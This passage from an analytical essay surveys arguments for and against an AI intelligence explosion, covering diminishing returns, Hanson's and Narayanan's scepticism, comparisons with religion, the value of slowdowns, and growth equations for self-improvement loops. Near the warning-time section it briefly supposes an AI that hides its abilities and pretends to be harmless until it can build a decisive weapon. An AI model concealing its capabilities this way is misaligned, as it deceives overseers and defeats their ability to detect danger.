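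He then gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond once you have caught the easy ones. He thinks this is a fact about the problem and would be true whoever did the fishing, so replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove it. Another is that more computing power has bought fairly modest gains in performance. His main figures are these:

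| Field | What researchers put in | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation | More than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, fewer than one in the 2000s |
| Farming in rich countries, 1971–1991 | Over 60% more research spending | Growth in crop yields fell by 15% |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times the research effort | The same rate of improvement as before |
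| Chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting, oil-reservoir modelling | Exponentially more computing power | Gains that were at best linear |

He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he doubts anyone believes they have.

Bottlenecks are another reason to expect self-improvement to be slow. If you speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Chip designers are approaching physical limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

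#### Chalmers and Bostrom

The series of ever-better machines that Chalmers described depended on the proportionality thesis. He supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important.

Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his example can't show that the thesis would hold after many rounds of improvement. He also argues that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and skill at design must be different things. Both objections seem right to me, and one man's career is very little evidence for a claim about what always happens.

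Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He wrote the speed at which intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. Intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If AI does the designing and optimisation power rises in proportion to I, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom assumed instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate proportional to I × I, so that intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

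He based the assumption on Moore's law combined with advances in software. If computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, each gain would have been getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort behind chips rose 18-fold, and that a computer with twice the capacity isn't twice as intelligent. Recalcitrance would then be rising. If it rose in proportion to intelligence, it would exactly cancel the extra effort, and intelligence would grow linearly.

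Bostrom suggested that an AI might improve suddenly by reading everything in the Library of Congress or through a single clever insight. Thorstad points out that humanity already has access to the Library of Congress. He agrees that a single insight could be enough, but says Bostrom gave no evidence that this is likely.

#### What is left of the argument

Thorstad's own example of chips is less discouraging than it looks. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, so if the effort required rose 18-fold, each doubling took about 15% more effort than the last. Companies supplied the extra effort by hiring more people and spending more money. If AI did the research, each doubling of computing capacity could double the number of AI researchers, while the effort needed for the next doubling would rise by only about 15%.

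This rough calculation leaves out the time needed to build factories and assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers helps as much as doubling the number of human ones. The returns to research on AI software may also be much lower than they were for chips. But it shows that an explosion can happen even though ideas keep getting harder to find, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

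The claim about modest gains in performance also depends on the units. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much in games between them. A program that starts level with an opponent and gains 400 points twice improves linearly on that scale, but its odds against that opponent rise to ten to one and then to a hundred to one. Thorstad invited his opponents to find a measure of AI performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon now does, though Thorstad could fairly ask why a model that handles tasks twice as long should count as twice as intelligent.

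The progress of 2025 and 2026, especially in mathematics, makes it hard to call the gains modest. But that progress may not be self-sustaining, because the companies were also buying far more chips. *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes this dispute in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed. Some sceptics complained that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public report, and others that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If they are right about the spending, Thorstad's pattern of huge inputs producing smaller gains still holds.

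His argument is strongest against the most ambitious forecasts, in which growth continues through many orders of magnitude. He acknowledges that diminishing returns may not be much of an obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Patel predicts six years' progress in one, a much smaller claim than Bostrom's. The argument about bottlenecks is stronger against Patel than the argument about ideas, because a bottleneck can limit progress as early as the first year.

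### Hanson's argument from economic history

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that improved itself until it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought this would be unlike almost anything in economic history.

In his view, progress comes mostly from very many small innovations, which many people and firms make and then copy, sell or share. A firm with a better tool gains an advantage, but its competitors soon buy the tool or build their own. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart hoped his team would use computers to build better tools and then use those tools to build even better ones, which is recursive self-improvement with people in the loop. Many of his ideas succeeded, but they spread through the industry, and his laboratory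 never got far ahead of it.

Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way. He thought a capable mind would consist mainly of a great deal of knowledge and many specialised skills, and that no team could get all of these from one brilliant design. He therefore had some sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer.

Yudkowsky gave more weight to design, arguing that no amount of trade between chimpanzees produces a civilisation. In his later reply to Chollet, who also thought that only civilisation as a whole could produce better AI, he cited the 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov and "the World". Thousands of players discussed their moves online, guided by four strong young players, and Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky inferred that people combine their abilities very inefficiently. An AI that could use every improvement immediately, without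 explaining it to anyone, might therefore do better than a much larger number of separate minds.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each turned out to be partly right. In line with Hanson's view, the leading models don't come from small teams. Building them takes data centres, thousands of staff and steady work on many details, such as how to filter training data. Competitors also catch up quickly. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that adversaries can match the best models within months. But a handful of companies built these models as large general systems rather than an economy of specialised modules, and the models learned most of their skills from data rather than hand-typed facts. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

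The bigger problem for Hanson's argument is that a single company may soon contain something like an economy, if it runs as many automated researchers as Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues envisage. Even if progress requires a huge number of small innovations, those researchers could produce them within the company. They would still have to test the innovations, though, and they might think too much alike to replace the variety of a real economy.

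Hanson thought economic growth could become much faster. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years or so under farming, and every 15 years under industry. In 2008 he wrote that another such jump would make it double every week to every month, and he thought computer copies of human brains might cause it. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project would leave everyone else behind, so his argument counts against a sudden takeover by one system but gives no reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

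### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more concerned with what happens after somebody builds a powerful model. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he expects AI's effects to arrive over decades, not months or years.

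"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and better models ease only some of those limits. A hospital that buys a better model is still bound by the same liability rules, and American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is widely recognised.

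*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives figures on how slowly people change their habits. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. These figures are now old, and OpenAI has since greatly increased the use of reasoning models by having ChatGPT select them automatically. That change suggests that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption in a day, at least when the barrier is that users have to pick the model from a menu themselves.

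"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, barely discussed recursive self-improvement, which surprised Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are largely outside the AI itself and can't be removed by better technical design.

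One of these obstacles, the need for real-world experience, affects what models can do as well as how people use them. Cotra described it to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. A self-driving car or an agent that books travel has to learn from its failures in real conditions. Developers have to wait for that experience to accumulate, and the public may not want to be part of the experiment. If most valuable skills have to be learned this way, even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for data.

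#### Where the argument reaches and where it doesn't

*ai is not normal technology* objects that a technology can have gradual effects and still be unlike earlier ones. I think a more serious problem is that an AI company can use its own model as soon as it works, without new customers or a change in the law, and its staff are among the keenest users of AI. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also expects deployment to be slow, but concedes that this is mostly a point about how AI spreads through industry and less about whether models can improve themselves. Models could advance very fast inside a few laboratories while most offices changed slowly.

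Slow adoption is less reassuring if the concern is harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. For misuse, they rely instead on defenders using the same capabilities well and on society becoming more resilient. So their claim that capability turns into power slowly is most convincing for uses that need many people's cooperation, such as reorganising a hospital, and least convincing for a cyberattack.

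By 2026 Narayanan was also writing about the laboratories themselves. Anthropic had published a chart showing that AI was taking over a growing share of its research tasks. Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are all different things. He offered three reasons to doubt that one leads smoothly to the next:

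- **Programming.** Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need programmers, and it isn't clear that users are much better off.
- **Work between tasks.** AI can take over any job that people understand well enough to specify. People will keep the work that connects those jobs, which is essential and hard to define, and so they will continue to limit the pace.
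- **Similar ideas.** Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If every researcher relies on similar models, their ideas may become more alike, and nobody may notice the loss for years.

These reasons bear directly on recursive self-improvement, and the evidence from programming is especially useful because AI is strongest at programming. It shows that automating most of a job's visible tasks needn't multiply its output, but leaves open whether people will always be needed for the rest. The second stage of AI 2027 begins when AI can choose its own research directions, which is the connecting work that Narayanan expects to stay with people. His own team found that AI agents were weak in creativity and judgement, but he doesn't base his case on this because he thinks developers might soon overcome those weaknesses.

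He thinks people should keep enough of a role to supervise the research, and that a closed loop with no people in it would be a better target for regulation than the size of a model. These recommendations make sense only if such a loop is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. Anyone who already expects that to happen can't take much reassurance from their argument.

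### Sceptics who accept that AI speeds up research

The newest sceptics concede much more than Chollet or Kelly did. Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself, and expects extraordinarily fast progress compared with nearly any other technology. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also accept that AI is speeding up AI research. But all three deny that the process will run away, because they think the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

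On this view, a laboratory could automate every research job without causing an intelligence explosion. Its rate of progress might rise sharply and stay at the new level, or rise for a while and then fall back. Evidence that AI has doubled the speed of research therefore doesn't refute the view. Strong evidence against it would be a speed-up that kept growing from one generation of models to the next without a matching increase in chips and staff.

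Naam admits that he may be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and the data on how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress are still poor.

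## The case that arguing about it is unproductive

Naam admits that the data is poor, and some people conclude from this that the debate is a waste of time. They make at least four separate complaints: that belief in an intelligence explosion is a religion, that the dispute is really politics, that no evidence could settle it, and that the answer wouldn't change what anyone should do. Critics often make several of these at once, but any of them could be true without the rest. For example, events can refute a religious prophecy, and a question that nobody can settle may still be very important.

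### The comparison with religion

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared belief in runaway AI to religion at length in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on Idle Words. He said believers imagine building something that would amount to a God rather than starting out with one, so even committed atheists can join in. In his account, they expect the machine to know everything, be able to do anything, and either save us or destroy us. They also believe that very little time is left and that the people trying to make it turn out well need money.

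Cegłowski also listed four ways believers hope to live forever. Tiny medical machines might keep their bodies young, a computer might run a scan of their brains, or an AI might reconstruct them from other people's memories. If the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it might have kept a backup. RealClearReligion's *AI Is Not God* (2025) quotes a similar remark by Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, about Silicon Valley's hope of rescuing people from death. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold Cegłowski's charge in June.

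Kelly also called superhuman AI a religious idea, and compared it to the cargo cults of Micronesia. In his account, islanders who had seen aircraft bring goods during the Second World War founded cults that prayed for the aircraft to return, and many people were still waiting fifty years later. The comparison is less convincing now than it was in 2017. The islanders did not make the cargo, whereas AI researchers build the systems they make predictions about, and some of their predictions have come true. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, said that even some of the most aggressive guesses from 10 or 15 years ago had come true.

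The writer Venkatesh Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, focused more on the believers. He noticed that those most convinced of general AI also tend to be convinced that they are the smartest people around. They have done well in a civilisation that rewards cleverness, so they imagine a future ruler of the world as something like themselves but cleverer. Rao, who is good at drawing two-by-two diagrams, compared their worry to a fear that somebody will discover a diagram that destroys the world.

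Rao also called general AI an "eschatological leap of faith" (eschatology is the part of a religion that deals with the end of the world). He meant that people defend a series of modest claims about better software and then assume that these add up to a godlike mind. To Rao, this is like expecting better and better aeroplanes to turn into a time machine. This criticism is fair when someone goes from automated programming to godlike AI without explaining the steps in between. It is less fair to the claim that AI will automate AI research, because people already do that research and explaining how they do it requires no new physics.

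According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded an actual AI church, then closed it in 2021 and gave its last $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund. He announced a relaunch in 2023 and said a couple of thousand people were joining him. But Cegłowski, Kelly and Rao were mostly describing people who would deny having a religion.

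#### What a resemblance can show

Cegłowski began his talk with a story that counts against his own argument. In 1945, physicists preparing to test the first atomic bomb wondered whether it would set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction between nitrogen nuclei could sustain itself, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. The bomb, which did work, was as apocalyptic an idea as the burning atmosphere. Both ideas were held by the same small group, working in secret on an enormous budget, so nobody could have told which was true by asking which sounded more religious.

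Cegłowski anticipated this objection. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years. You could take the inside view and examine their arguments, which might be so good that you can't find the flaw. Or you could take the outside view and notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He recommended the outside view partly because he knew he was easily persuaded. Scott Alexander had noticed the same weakness in himself as a young man, when he read several crackpot histories, believed each in turn, then saw that they contradicted one another.

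This is sensible advice for someone who can't judge the argument, but the outside view can change when different people make the argument. In 2016 Cegłowski could describe the believers as enthusiasts with strange ideas about immortality. Ten years later they include Hinton and Bengio, whose methods the whole industry uses, so a reader who judges the argument by its supporters now has more reason to listen.

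The comparison with religion is more useful as a warning against reading too much into the number of believers. Suppose clever people would expect an intelligence explosion 60% of the time if one were coming and 10% of the time if one weren't. Someone who starts at even odds and learns that a clever person expects an explosion should then raise their estimate from 50% to about 86%. But perhaps the promise of eternal life would persuade half of clever people even if no explosion were coming, in which case the estimate should rise only to about 55%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how an idea's emotional appeal makes its popularity weaker evidence. The estimate still doesn't fall below 50%, so the comparison isn't evidence against an explosion.

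People make the same charge against sceptics. In *No nonsense*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2013) answered a mathematician who thought the intelligence explosion was not a subject for science. One commenter compared the mathematician's reasoning to that of creationists, who say that if a single cell is hard to make, a human being must be far too improbable to have evolved. Another told Häggström that the intelligence explosion was his Loch Ness monster. Kelly called the belief in superhuman AI an orthodoxy and his own five objections heresies. An insult that both sides can use doesn't help anyone choose between them.

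Cegłowski and Rao each made a better comparison, to alchemy. Rao thought general AI had inspired some talented people to build interesting systems, as the search for the philosopher's stone had prompted real chemistry, but by 2021 he felt the alchemy was starting to get in the way. Cegłowski pointed out that alchemists were careful experimenters who were right that matter is made of tiny particles and that one metal can become another, although the gold produced is radioactive. By that comparison, people who dream of an intelligence explosion could be right about the main idea and wrong about nearly all the details.

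### Camps and money

Political arguments are hard to settle partly because people's opinions often show which side they are on, and sometimes affect their income. Rao described something like this when he said he restates his scepticism about general AI every few years, much as he periodically tells his religious relatives that he isn't religious.

In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, writes that the debate reminds him of the climate movement. He says that movement began with carbon emissions and became a broader campaign against growth, which treated energy use as a kind of disease. He fears the same could happen with recursive self-improvement. When METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had sped up, some prominent people in AI safety said they felt physically ill. Ball doesn't dismiss them, because people with their worldview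 have been right about a lot so far, but he thinks the conversation has become unfocused and extreme.

Ball thinks much of the trouble comes from using the same term for companies using AI to make better AI and for AI planning and building its own successor. He compares the first to smiths using iron to make more iron, and to railways carrying the materials for more railways. He sees ample evidence of the first and almost none of the second. He would support laws that keep people in control of how AI companies develop new systems, but he worries that campaigners will try to stop companies from using AI in AI research at all. His remedy for a politicised argument is to argue more precisely, which implies that he still thinks arguing can be useful.

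#### Money

Salvaggio published his article on 17 November 2026, two days before Anthropic, which hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, was due to start trading. He described the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom, emphasizing the word "boom". He also pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the METR report, which was leading influential observers to expect self-improvement sooner, and that the company had kept the most useful evidence out of the public version. Fortune (2026) had noted a similar coincidence in June, when Anthropic warned about self-improving AI and urged an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

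But most of Salvaggio's argument doesn't depend on money. The agents in a swarm are usually copies of one model with the same training. He expects a closed loop of such agents to amplify what is already there until it turns into noise, like a microphone too near its own loudspeaker, because a system needs variety from outside to improve. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but kept following lines of work that had obviously failed.

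Salvaggio thinks that people who want to believe in imminent self-improvement will be tempted to blame this on today's models. That may be so, but they could also be right, since newer models might do better. Someone has to repeat the experiment on newer models to find out, and people's financial interests won't change the result.

Financial interests are a good reason to discount what a company says about itself, but it is hard to tell by how much, or even in which direction. In a stock-market filing that Ball quotes, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which gives them reason to be truthful in a filing, but also to list every risk their lawyers can think of. A company that wants to avoid regulation also has an interest in politicians thinking the intelligence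 explosion is a fantasy.

Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that anyone with a firm timetable seemed to him "deluded or selling something". But he also found it hard to ignore that many leaders of the top laboratories believe they are close to self-improving systems and are worried about it.

The dispute doesn't divide neatly into optimists about technology who expect an explosion and critics of the industry who deny it, as it would if it were mainly about belonging to a side. Noah Smith, the economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, introduced Naam as normally one of the most wide-eyed of techno-optimists, yet Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is far too weak to run away. Hanson expected the world economy to double within weeks, but not because one machine had improved itself past everyone else. Häggström defended the study of intelligence explosions while saying he was agnostic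 about whether one would happen. Such combinations are what you'd expect if at least some people are following the arguments.

### Whether evidence could settle it

After Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate came out as a free book, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about it for Econlib (2013). He was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He wrote that clever adults don't become steadily cleverer, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. He thought the debate "comes down to fallbacks", meaning the rules people return to when the arguments run out. Yudkowsky's fallback seemed to be that this time is different, while Caplan's was that he would believe it when he saw it.

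Caplan had found a real difficulty. Nobody has ever watched a machine improve itself far beyond the human level, so every forecast relies on analogy. Astral Codex Ten describes how this can degenerate into "reference class tennis", in which people trade competing analogies. In its parody, one side argues that AI will be slow because it is an economic change like the Industrial Revolution, and the other that it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. They end up arguing that AI is slow because it has a hard case like a turtle, and fast because it is dangerous like a tiger.

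Caplan's readers objected to his evidence. Several said that people can't rewrite their own brains, whereas a machine could rewrite its software. Others said that people do become more intelligent through education, writing and computers. One reader, Stephen Diamond, noticed that these objections conflict, and took this to mean that Caplan's argument deserved more respect than it was getting.

Another reader asked whether Caplan would have waited to see the first atomic bomb before leaving Hiroshima. "I'll believe it when I see it" is a good rule if you lose little by waiting, but if the event is dangerous and comes with little warning, you may have to act while you still doubt it will happen.

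#### Sumpter and Häggström

David Sumpter, the mathematician Häggström was answering, had made the complaint more carefully. Scientists build a model, compare its predictions with data, and revise it. Sumpter said in the discussion that he would have liked to do this for the intelligence explosion but didn't know where to start. He could extrapolate Moore's law, study programs that play quiz games, or look at advances in bioengineering, but each model would need many numbers he couldn't estimate. He would end up with many plausible models, only some of which predicted an explosion.

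Häggström replied that nobody can directly test a forecast about the climate decades from now either. Climate scientists deduce it from things they can test today, such as the greenhouse effect and the way carbon moves between the air, the sea and living things. Similarly, no one has ever put a newborn baby in a tank of fuming nitric acid for half an hour, but we can be sure from chemistry and physiology that the baby wouldn't survive. A claim can therefore be scientific even if nobody has tested it directly, as long as it follows from claims that people have tested. He admitted that climate forecasts were incomparably better supported than forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

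Häggström also attacked what he took to be a second argument of Sumpter's, that an intelligence explosion must be far less likely than, say, a robot that can stay on its feet in a gust of wind, because it would be much harder to achieve. One task can be far harder than another and nearly as likely to succeed, as Häggström illustrated with the Gothenburg half marathon, which he had started 16 times and finished every time. He put his chance of finishing the next one at 0.97 and his chance of completing its first 500 metres at 0.995, although the full race is 42 times as long.

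Sumpter answered that he had never called an explosion unlikely, only said that it made no sense to discuss it with the data available. By the end, the two men nearly agreed that subjects range from well supported to barely supported, and that the intelligence explosion was far toward the barely supported end in 2013. Sumpter added that climate science had become better supported because researchers collected more data, not because they thought harder.

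#### Untested or untestable

The same can happen to the intelligence explosion. Cegłowski said that AI risk was out of reach of experiment "given our current technology", and the technology has since changed. Several laboratories now have AI that can do a noticeable share of their research, which none had in 2013, and outsiders have begun to measure how much faster those laboratories are progressing.

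Some versions of the forecast are easy to test. Anyone with access to a laboratory's records could check whether the generation time that Ord describes is shrinking towards zero, as infinite growth would require. Forecasts with dates can also be tested. The novelist Vernor Vinge expected the Singularity, his name for the point at which superhuman AI makes the future unpredictable, to arrive between 2005 and 2030, so his forecast can soon be checked. But no amount of waiting could refute the bare claim that an intelligence explosion will happen one day.

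Even a forecast that is testable in principle may be hard to test early. For example, a loop with a loop gain of 0.9 will die away, while one with a loop gain of 1.1 will sustain itself. If both begin with a 1% improvement, the first three rounds add up to about 2.7% for the weaker loop and 3.3% for the stronger, a gap that poor measurements could easily hide. After 20 rounds, the totals are about 9% and 57%. The evidence will become much clearer with time, but most of it may come too late to help anyone prepare.

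Soares and Bensinger suggest making the argument more productive in the meantime by asking people for their predictions before the results come in. Soares wrote in 2022 that he had been offering his to critics since 2015 and that few had taken him up on it. He and Bensinger also conceded that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. They could concede this only because Soares had held a view definite enough to be wrong. In January 2015 he had put the chance that deep learning would go all the way to general AI at between 10% and 40%.

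### Whether the answer matters

In the Noahpinion post of 21 November 2026 that quoted Patel's arithmetic, Smith accepted that an intelligence explosion would be a very big deal. He doubted that arguing about it was useful. In Noahpinion he gives roughly this argument:

1. If AI can reach a threshold at which an explosion starts, it will reach it sooner or later.
2. Slowing AI progress by half would only move the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030.
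3. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and a complete halt is out of reach.
4. Research on making AI safe couldn't keep up with an explosion anyway.
5. Without an explosion, steady progress will still make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

For the third step, Smith relies on Vinge, who argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first. Smith is slightly more hopeful than Vinge, because he thinks frightened governments and companies could manage a slowdown.

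Smith's fifth step, his best, is that AI's rise in mathematics took only three years, yet nobody calls it an intelligence explosion. He adds that even smooth progress may have sudden effects. Studies of electrification and computerised machinery have found that firms tend to ignore a technology until it becomes worth buying and then adopt it quickly. Someone living through the next twenty years might not be able to tell whether an explosion had happened.

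Soares and Bensinger partly agree with Smith. They wrote in 2022 that AI might become capable of killing everyone before it could do much to improve itself, so disaster might not require recursive self-improvement. But they also suggest that arguing has been useful. If AI's eventual superiority now seems too obvious to discuss, that may be because somebody argued for it around 2010, when most people denied it or ignored the subject. Smith's fifth step would have needed a long defence then.

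#### What a slowdown would buy

Smith's dates hide an important variable. If the explosion is T years away at the present pace, and the world cuts the pace to a fraction p of what it was, the delay is:

T × (1/p − 1)

If the explosion is five years away, halving the pace of progress delays it by five years, and cutting the pace to a quarter delays it by 15. If it is 20 years away, just halving the pace delays it by 20. The same slowdown therefore gains more time when the explosion is further off, so anyone who wants to know what a slowdown would achieve has to estimate how near the explosion is.

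His claim that only a complete halt would work is also too strong. Whether a loop sustains itself depends on how companies use AI as well as how capable the AI is. Suppose fully automated research had a loop gain of 1.2, and a rule requiring people to choose each new direction cut it to 0.8. A 1% improvement would then lead to a total improvement of about 5% before the effect died out, while ordinary progress continued. The rule would have to bind every serious competitor, so Vinge's objection applies here too, and the loop gain might rise above 1 again as models improved. But governments would have a target between half speed and a full halt.

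#### Warning time

The speed of takeoff also affects what people should do now. Astral Codex Ten sets out the difference, which comes to roughly this:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | People can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes dangerous | Most experts may still think it is decades away |
| Safety research | Researchers can test weaker systems and learn from mistakes | Solutions have to be ready in advance, with no trial and error |
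| Control | Many companies and governments compete, and none has full control | Whoever has the first such AI may control everything |
| Best use of effort now | Preparing governments and companies to steer | Getting the technical details right |

Smith's fourth step makes this choice more urgent. If safety research can't keep up once an explosion has begun, researchers have to finish the safety work beforehand, and they need to know how long they have.

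Yudkowsky doubts that a slow takeoff would give much useful warning. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads until after AI had become dangerous, so the public would see less change than the laboratories did. An AI might also hide its abilities. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, it has to pretend to be harmless for only a year. If Yudkowsky is right, governments can't wait for visible effects on the economy, and measurements inside the laboratories become more valuable.

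#### What the extra years are worth

Smith jokes that we could spend two or five extra years with our loved ones and trying new restaurants. For eight billion people, five extra years adds up to 40 billion years of life. The extra time might also improve the outcome. If five more years of safety research cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone from 10% to 8%, it would save 160 million lives on average. Those percentages are invented too, and someone who thinks the original risk is one in a million would get a far smaller number.

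Ball expects AI to revolutionize medicine in the near term, so a delay would also mean that people die of diseases AI might have cured. Whether the extra years are worth those deaths depends on how likely an intelligence explosion is and how dangerous it would be.

Cegłowski had a different worry about priorities. He liked to quote John Rich's warning that cholera will kill a lot of people if everybody contemplates the infinite and nobody fixes the drains. He wanted programmers to think about surveillance and the careless use of data instead. This is a good argument against everybody working on superintelligence, but we can't use it to decide how many people should. Häggström faced the same question when Sumpter brought up research funding, and he pointed out that much more money already went to climate research.

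Kelly compared superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which is too unlikely to govern city planning but possible enough that we should pay some people to look out for asteroids. That seems a sensible way to divide the effort. But astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, while a government that wanted to follow Kelly's advice about AI would first have to decide whether his estimate of the odds was more accurate than Patel's.

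## How strong the feedback loop must be

A self-improvement loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Several groups have tried to work out whether it does, and most start from an equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology in general advances.

### The growth equation

Let S stand for the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R stand for research effort. S then grows at this rate:

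growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. λ (lambda) measures the returns to working in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. In Jones's theory, as Ord explains it, λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and have to coordinate. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size makes progress half as fast once software has doubled.

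A team of fixed size therefore slows down whenever β is above zero, so an explosion requires R to rise as well. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers, and so R, rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

Growth gets faster as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slower if λ is smaller. Economists usually write this as the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so the threshold is r = 1.

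Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If software has improved at a steady pace, R^λ must have risen as fast as S^β, so S has doubled λ/β times, which is r, for every doubling of R. For the computer chips in Thorstad's argument, a little over four doublings of research effort produced about 21 doublings of transistor counts, so r was about 5.

Suppose that β = 1 and the first doubling of software takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it.

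| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.2 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 6.9 months | 121 months |

At r = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period:

6 + 5.2 + 4.5 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

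At r = 0.8 the process slows but doesn't stop. Software efficiency still doubles ten times in ten years, making it about a thousand times as high.

### Why nothing reaches infinity

Software can't become infinitely efficient, since any useful program has to do some computing. Some parts of it are already close to their limits. If the low-level routines that run a model use half of a chip's capacity, better routines can at most double their efficiency. The equation also ignores the time a laboratory needs to train and test a new model in each round of improvement.

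Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest possible doubling takes three months. The loop with r = 1.2 reaches that limit after 23 months, when software is 32 times as efficient as at the start. If the limit is one month, the loop reaches it after 39 months, when software is nearly 8,000 times as efficient. In both cases growth then continues at a steady exponential rate. Efficiency never becomes infinite, but it can still grow fast enough that most people would call it an explosion. How far it rises before the growth rate levels off depends heavily on how quickly a laboratory can complete a round.

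Ord's paper is mostly about this last stretch, where the curve turns vertical. He writes the general model with A for an AI's ability:

rate of increase of A = k × A^p

At p = 0 ability rises in a straight line, at p = ½ it rises with the square of time, and at p = 1 it grows exponentially. Above 1, it follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. (Ord calls the exponent r, but it equals 1 + λ − β, so in general it is a different number from the r above. Both cross 1 at the same point.)

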